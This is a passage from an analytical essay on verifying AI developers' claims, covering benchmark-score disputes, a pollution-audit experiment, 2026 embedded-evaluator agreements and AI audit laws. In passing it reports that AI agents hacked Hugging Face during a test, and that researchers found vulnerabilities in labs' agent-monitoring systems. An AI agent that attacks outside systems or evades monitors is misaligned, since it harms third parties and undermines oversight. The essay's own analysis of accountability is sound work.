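The latest of these disputes involves two scores that ARC Prize published for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its newer test, ARC-AGI-3. In this test, a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments by acting in them. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched the model, ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with another.

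ARC Prize's standard harness treats every company's model alike. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed for managing context, the information a model has in front of it at any point during a long task. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test, which is true only of the higher score. The Next Web disagreed in an article headed *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize regards 62.7% as the figure to use when comparing models, and says it isn't claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most tasks.

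OpenAI's handling of its own figures gave sceptics another reason for doubt. Fortune (2026) found that an advance draft of the launch announcement listed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 98.6%, while the published version listed it as 99.99%. Scores for other models also changed. In one comparison, the score for a rival Anthropic model fell from 87.8% to 78% within about three hours and was 83% the next day. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company always verifies results before publication and that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal.

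OpenAI also pointed out that ARC Prize had independently found that Astra scored 99.9%, which is good evidence that OpenAI didn't invent the score. But ARC Prize confirmed only that one number in a long announcement. Its result doesn't explain why the rival's figure kept changing after publication, which is more suspicious because OpenAI had an interest in that figure being low.

Neither side says the other's number is wrong, so a third run with either harness would not settle the dispute. Which score matters depends on what the reader wants to know. For a customer who will use Astra with OpenAI's context features, 99.9% may be the better guide. Someone comparing Astra with a rival needs the score from the standard harness, or else a score for the rival in the best harness its own maker can build. There may be no clear answer to how much of the achievement belongs to the model alone, because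 even the standard harness involves a choice about what help to give.

Pre-registering a harness would have stopped anyone from choosing between the two figures afterwards, but people could still have argued about which harness to register.

### Sorting the disputes by what people contested

| What people contested | Case | What checking found | Recorded reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number | o3 on FrontierMath, 25% | About 10%, with a different version and set of problems | Critics saw similar gaps as a reason for more distrust |
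| The model tested | o3 on ARC-AGI-1, 76% and 88% | The released model was a different one, and scored 53% on its medium setting | Marcus's low trust in OpenAI fell further |
| The model tested | Llama 4 on LMArena, 1417 | The released model ranked far lower | LMArena changed its rules; LeCun later said the results were "fudged" |
| The validity of the test | FrontierMath's problems | Errors in 42% of them | Epoch corrected the test |
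| The interpretation | Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% and 99.9%, depending on the harness | ARC Prize and OpenAI still emphasise different scores |

A re-run was suited only to the first dispute, and it did not settle even that one because Epoch tested a later version of o3. OpenAI could have done much to resolve both arguments about o3 by letting a verifier keep using the December version, with the same computing power, after the demonstration.

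No doubter in these cases is on record as saying that a re-run restored their trust. The same is true of the 2025 Olympiad medals. But this is weaker evidence against verification than it looks. When a second test produced a lower score, more distrust was a fairly sensible response. People who are satisfied by a confirmation also have less reason to write about it than critics have to write about a disappointing re-run, so the record would probably look much the same if many people were quietly reassured.

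The organisations' responses are easier to trace than the individuals'. LMArena changed its rules after publishing its data, and Epoch corrected its problems after reviewing them. Both could do this because they had the records, and neither needed the developer's permission to examine them.

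## Who pays, chooses and admits the verifier, and who may publish

LMArena and Epoch could act on their own because they already held the records. A verifier who wants to see the logs behind M's 98% usually has to ask the developer, which may also choose her, pay her and decide what she can publish. Each of these powers gives her a reason to be lenient with the developer. Readers can seldom tell from her report whether she was, because they have nothing to compare it with.

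The best evidence on how much a verifier's terms matter comes from audits of factory pollution in India, where researchers could repeat the auditors' measurements. The audits covered chimneys and waste water, so this evidence can only suggest what might happen in AI.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a certified outside firm. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The rules looked reasonably strict, since no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed false reports.

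Even so, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites auditors and factories as saying that a factory could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). The average price was about 24,000 rupees, well below the estimated cost of taking and analysing the required samples, which suggests that auditors often didn't take them.

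Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator to try something different at 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half in the old system and randomly moved the rest to a new one for two years. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
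- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Repeating one reading in five is a stronger deterrent than it sounds, because if an auditor made up five readings, there was a 67% chance that a college would repeat at least one of them.

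Near the end of the second year, the colleges took readings at factories in both systems. In the old system, they found about 56% of readings within the legal limit, while the auditors had reported about 85%. The auditors' figures for particles from boiler chimneys were especially suspicious. The auditors reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Auditors who invented numbers apparently chose ones that were legal but not low enough to attract attention.

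In the new system, the auditors reported about 67% of readings within the limit and the colleges found about 62%, a gap of about 5 percentage points, down from 29. Some firms worked in both systems at the same time, and they also reported far more violations at factories in the new system than in the old one. So the improvement didn't come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest ones had cut their water pollution. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the average difference, because part of it comes from a few extreme readings in the old system.

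Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the parts as a package, they can't tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments mattered, but the researchers hadn't randomised the payments' timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A fixed fee achieves little if the factory can still pick a lenient auditor, and a randomly assigned auditor may still skip the tests if the fee doesn't cover them. Without repeat visits, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor.

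Two things about Gujarat don't carry over easily to AI. First, the colleges and the auditors measured the same pollutants with the same standard methods, so a difference between their results was hard to explain away. A second team that re-ran a random fifth of the tests on M would catch an invented score, but not a set of requests that was too easy. Second, the regulator had real power over the factories. It had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them at least once in the year before the experiment, so a polluter had reason to fear a truthful report.

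The experiment also measured only whether reports were true, so we don't know whether people living near the factories trusted the new reports more than the old ones, or even knew that the system had changed.

### How accountants and rating agencies are paid

Companies generally choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, and many borrowers pay the agencies that rate their debt. Reformers have tried to limit the effects of these arrangements without ending them. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of public companies under a non-profit overseer, which decides who may do these audits and can investigate and fine the auditors. US law also restricts the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the SEC supported making companies change auditors regularly, but that proposal failed.

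In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required payment upfront. An agency paid upfront has less to lose by giving a rating the client dislikes, although it may still worry about getting the next job.

Duflo and colleagues cite some evidence that the worry is justified. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors. Finance therefore offers AI plenty of experience with conflict-of-interest rules, but little with taking the choice of auditor away from the client.

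### The agreements of 2026

AI developers began to admit outsiders on new terms in 2026. During a test in July, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then invited METR to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms and the findings.

In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further by hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the arrangements Anthropic announced on 15 October. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter quotes the announcements by OpenAI and one of the four, Apollo Research.

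| Verifier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI (Hugging Face incident) | Three people on site for six days; more than 1,000 transcripts; OpenAI set the scope | OpenAI could redact any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with office space, company hardware and access much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public |
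| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; selected models and the tests OpenAI uses to check their alignment | Can't publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
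| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who study the inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings |

METR also has a new agreement with OpenAI to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than the survey METR had proposed.

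In all these cases, the developer chose the verifier. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside large banks to spot dangerous risks early. It admits that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Unlike Anthropic, a bank can't choose its examiner or decide to do without one.

### Who decides what readers see

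Publication rights have been the hardest part to negotiate. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared that reports would reveal trade secrets. That fear has some basis, since the details that show how risky a model is are often the ones that would help a rival. A source told Reuters that Anthropic had become more flexible as the talks went on.

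Anthropic ended up with three tiers of evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute publicly. METR is in the third tier, which has roughly the same publication rights as the second but also gives evaluators employee-like access.

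The grounds for redaction strongly affect what a reader can infer from a report. To redact something, Anthropic has to cite a category agreed in advance. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says these categories include customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. A finding by METR that Anthropic had ignored its own release rules seems unlikely to fit any of those.

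OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is looser. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Nearly everything Apollo sees inside OpenAI will be confidential, though, so OpenAI could usually give a legitimate reason for removing something it also found embarrassing, and outsiders couldn't tell which reason had mattered.

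Apollo's main protection is that it can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Suppose it reports that training gave a model no incentive to subvert its developers, and OpenAI removes half the evidence. Apollo could warn readers that the remaining half supports the conclusion much less well. Readers would still have to trust Apollo's judgment, but they would know that the published evidence was incomplete.

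METR used a similar device in its report on the Hugging Face incident. It states on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is informative because METR could have used the same space to tell readers that something important was missing.

METR's private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

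A verifier who is completely free to publish can also leave the main question unanswered if the developer decides what she can study. OpenAI's own investigation of the incident and its plans to prevent another were outside METR's scope. METR seems to have written its report carefully, but readers can't learn from it whether OpenAI responded honestly.

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from gossip and honest misunderstandings, but if an employee reveals a problem that nobody wrote down, Apollo may be unable to publish it.

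### OpenAI's pledge and the dismissed researchers

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's four agreements and thinks the organisations are good choices, but says the terms fall well short of what the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The projects are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which Mowshowitz considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

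OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House accord and describes them as a first phase. The company points out that norms for this kind of assessment are still unsettled, so a cautious start is defensible. The agreements would be easier to accept as a first phase if OpenAI had said when employee-level access would follow.

The agreements also came after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during a safety collaboration with outsiders. He doesn't say whether the dismissals were justified.

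The three researchers have since criticised the November agreements, which they say make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in his last week at the company he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer.

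Both accounts could be true, because OpenAI's reason is about how the researchers handled information, and their criticism of the company is about how it treats evaluators. Someone who has just lost a job may judge a former employer harshly, but Balesni was also describing something he had seen inside the company. Neither account establishes whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule.

OpenAI dismissed three employees over information shared with outsiders. For anyone judging the new assessments, the effect on the remaining staff may matter more than who was right. Even if the dismissals were fair, an engineer who knows about them may now tell a visiting assessor less than she is allowed to. This is a good reason for assessors to interview staff privately, which METR had asked developers to permit shortly before Anthropic's announcement.

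### Taking no money from the developer

METR takes no payment from developers, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It used roughly $400,000 worth of model usage in the Hugging Face investigation.

That is a large gift, but METR could probably manage without it. The free usage was worth less than 1% of the commitments METR raised in six months of 2026, which its *Updates* puts at about $71 million. METR's donors, who give money to study the dangers of AI, may be more interested in hearing about dangers than in hearing that a model is safe, but this would bias METR against the developers and so make its favourable findings more convincing.

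Donations can't buy access, however. METR says in a footnote to its Hugging Face report that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that its staff knew they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says these considerations affected judgement calls its staff made while drafting, editing and redacting the report, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. A verifier that refuses all payment can therefore still have a reason to go easy on the companies it checks.

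METR's record counts against the suspicion that Anthropic admits only evaluators who agree with it. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026) had seen non-public material and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim of very low risk. Five months later, Anthropic still gave METR more access than any other evaluator. This does not show how other developers would react to an unfavorable review.

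SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in a more awkward position. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the current review. Starting a new partner with less sensitive material is sensible, but it means SecureBio is reviewing a company that will soon decide whether to expand SecureBio's role.

### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

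Accenture has closer financial ties to Anthropic than METR has, and it also promotes Anthropic's AI tools. Kalkar and colleagues cite its partnership with Anthropic as an example of evaluation that a company commissions and pays for. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the evaluations. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture and Anthropic expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work.

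US accounting reforms tried to end this sort of tie by restricting what else an auditor can sell to its client. If Faculty concluded that M was unsafe, that conclusion could hurt sales of a product that another part of Accenture recommends to its customers. According to Clubic, Anthropic requires its evaluators to have no stake in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Accenture does not seem to meet a strict reading of that condition.

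The arrangement has some advantages. Accenture is a large firm with many other clients, so losing Anthropic might hurt it less than losing a main client would hurt a small consultancy. The deal isn't exclusive, and Accenture plans to evaluate other developers too. It also knows how businesses use AI from day to day, which few safety researchers do. Accenture could help Anthropic find problems to fix, even if its findings do little to reassure people who distrust Anthropic.

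Something similar applies to Goodfire, whose main readers will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks its project looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that might buy its verifier has an unusual kind of influence over it.

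### Closer access and greater dependence

Verifiers still need to work closely with developers. Someone who can only send requests to M can count its refusals, but can't see whether the developer's staff investigate when an internal copy of M misbehaves. Verifiers could also hardly test a developer's internal monitoring from outside. In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI and reported a number of new vulnerabilities in October.

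*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for verifiers working inside the companies. It adds that even the Hugging Face investigators lacked access they needed, because they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. A verifier with more access could have said more about what happened.

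But the more a verifier relies on access that the developer can withdraw, the more she has to lose by annoying the developer. An outsider who buys an ordinary account and sends M 500 requests risks very little. An embedded team may have spent months learning how the company works, and much of that knowledge will be useless elsewhere if the company doesn't renew the agreement. The team's findings will probably be better informed, but a suspicious reader will have more reason to wonder what the team left out.

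The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has published minimum conditions for making embedded assessments credible. Charnock and colleagues also recommend terms, several of which address the problem of dependence directly:

- The parties agree on access, confidentiality, independence and legal protection before work begins.
- The evaluator gets any information it asks for unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it must share with the evaluator.
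- Assessment is continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months.
- The developer sees a report before publication and can redact only narrowly defined sensitive information.
- The evaluator keeps editorial control and tells readers whether a redaction matters to the conclusions.
- Serious problems that the company hasn't resolved go to its board or another oversight body.

Regular reports are useful because readers who expect one every three months can take a missing report as a warning. If the verifier instead decides case by case when to publish, a developer can press her to wait, and the public won't notice a report that never appears. Requiring the developer to give a reason for each refusal also makes it harder to withhold access quietly, though the reason need not be a good one.

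A developer that agreed to all of these terms would still have chosen the evaluator and could still decline to renew the arrangement. It would lose the power to decline only if someone else required the assessment.

### What the laws require

Governments have started to write rules for verifiers. The rules differ on whether a developer must use a verifier and on who chooses it. The survey by Kalkar and colleagues is the source for most of the American measures below.

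| Measure | Must developers use a verifier? | Who decides on the verifier? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (passed September 2026) | No | A state agency designates organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods |
| California AB 1405 | No, but AI auditors must register by 2029 | The state keeps the register |
| Connecticut HB 5222 (passed May 2026) | Pilot programme | The state can select up to five organisations |
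| Illinois SB 315 (became law July 2026) | Yes, every year from 2028, for large frontier developers | The developer hires the auditor |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed in the US Congress) | Yes, every six months, for large frontier developers | The Department of Commerce would license verifiers |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Yes, for companies that sign it | The developer must ensure that qualified independent evaluators do the work |

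Illinois has the firmest audit requirement of the American laws already passed, but like Gujarat's old system, it lets the audited company choose its auditor. A developer must "annually retain a third party" to audit its compliance, according to the law as quoted by Charnock and colleagues. Gujarat's audits were also compulsory, and qualified firms carried them out, yet letting factories choose their auditors was enough to create a market in worthless reports. Requiring an audit ensures that one takes place, but it may also ensure demand for lenient auditors.

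Illinois may do better than Gujarat. Gujarat's reports went to the factory and the regulator, whereas an AI auditor may have a public reputation to protect. The Illinois law also covers only a few large developers, so journalists and researchers can watch each audit closely. But a new audit firm with little reputation could still attract clients by being lenient.

The Illinois law requires a developer to publish a framework describing, among other things, how it uses outside parties to assess catastrophic risks. The auditor checks compliance with this part of the law, so a developer could pass an honest audit with a framework that requires little of its outside assessors. The FTC's assessment of Google's privacy programme had a similar weakness, because Google had set the goals.

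California's law has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. State designation should help customers decide whether to take a verifier seriously, but it won't get a developer to accept verification if it prefers not to be checked.

The FRONTIER AI Act would go further than either state by combining compulsory assessment with official licensing. But licensing controls only who may be a verifier, and a separate rule is needed to control who checks whom. If developers could choose freely among licensed verifiers, they could still favour the lenient ones. Gujarat already had certification, and the researchers added random assignment and changed how auditors were paid and checked.

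Connecticut's pilot is therefore an interesting experiment despite its small size. The state selects the verifiers, who assess AI systems against standards set by the state. If Connecticut also decided which verifier examined which system, the pilot would come fairly close to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat.

### Verifiers that the government runs

A government could also do the checking itself. A public institute doesn't depend on developers for money or contracts, and a legislature can give it the right to enter their premises. Charnock and colleagues cite nuclear power, banking and meat production, where American law provides for on-site inspectors. An inspector with a legal right of entry can write a harsh report without worrying about being invited back. An institute that tests models only by agreement with developers has to protect its relationships with them, much as METR does.

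Public institutes have ties to politicians, who set their budgets and choose their leaders. A government that wants its national AI companies to succeed may not welcome an alarming report about one of them. The US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in 2026 that CAISI was about to get a new director. Even if the new director is an excellent choice, a reader who distrusts the administration could discount CAISI's next favourable result because of the appointment alone.

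Trust in an AI institute could split along party lines, as trust in outside auditors did in the election experiments. If only one party's supporters trusted the institute, it would add little to public confidence, however good its tests were. Having institutes in several countries test the same model would help somewhat, because a reader who suspects one government of protecting its industry has less reason to suspect the others of protecting that industry.

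### Paying verifiers from a common fund

Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that would pay qualified verifiers, separating the people who pay for evaluations from the people who carry them out. They want verifiers to be financially independent of the companies they examine without burdening taxpayers, so most of the money would probably come from the AI industry.

Cost is not an obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their most basic audit would cost up to $600,000. If six developers each needed one every six months, the fund would have to raise up to $7.2 million a year, or $30 million if each needed a much deeper audit at $5 million a year. By comparison, Anthropic and Accenture expect to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on their evaluation partnership.

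The Gujarat results are encouraging for this proposal, but the study didn't test all of it. The researchers raised the money for the central pool, and the factories paid nothing into it. In AI, the companies being verified would pay into the fund, and because only a handful are large, each large company's contribution would matter. If contributions were voluntary, a company that disliked a report could stop paying and leave the fund short. A compulsory levy would prevent this if the law fixed the amount and companies couldn't bargain over it each year.

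Pooling the money also does little if developers keep the power to choose, because M's developer would still pick a friendly verifier. The fund would need to assign verifiers, which would make whoever ran it the obvious target for lobbying. A board made up mostly of developers would bring back the original problem in a less visible form. A board with seats for customers, researchers and the industry's critics would be more convincing, although its members might struggle to agree on a verifier.

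Random assignment needs enough qualified verifiers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year, and more of them wanted to join the experiment than the researchers could use. Very few organisations can assess a frontier AI model, and they aren't interchangeable. SecureBio's knowledge of biology, for example, would be of limited use in investigating agents that hack. For now, a fund might have to draw at random from two or three suitable candidates, or appoint the best one for a fixed term that the developer can't shorten.

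A fixed term would also give a verifier time to use what she had learned about the company's systems. If it lasted, say, three years and couldn't be renewed, she would have no need to please the developer to win reappointment, though she might still want to please it in the hope of a job there. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods to protect trade secrets, and a ban on joining the developer for a year or two would also make the hope of a job less of an influence.

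If such a fund worked, it could make a confirmation much more persuasive to a fair-minded doubter, because the developer would no longer choose or pay the verifier. That would remove one of the main reasons for the verifier to share the evaluator's motives. To treat the verifier as impartial, the doubter would also need evidence that verifiers report bad results when they find them. The fund could provide it by paying a second team to repeat a fifth of the tests unannounced, as the colleges did in Gujarat, and to add requests that the first verifier hadn't used.

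A fund can't guarantee the verifier access, however. A company that no longer chooses or pays its verifier could still give her slow computers, incomplete logs and staff who are always busy. The law would have to give her a right of access, and the fund should pay her full fee even if she reports that she saw too little to reach a conclusion. Otherwise she would have a financial reason to reach one without enough evidence.
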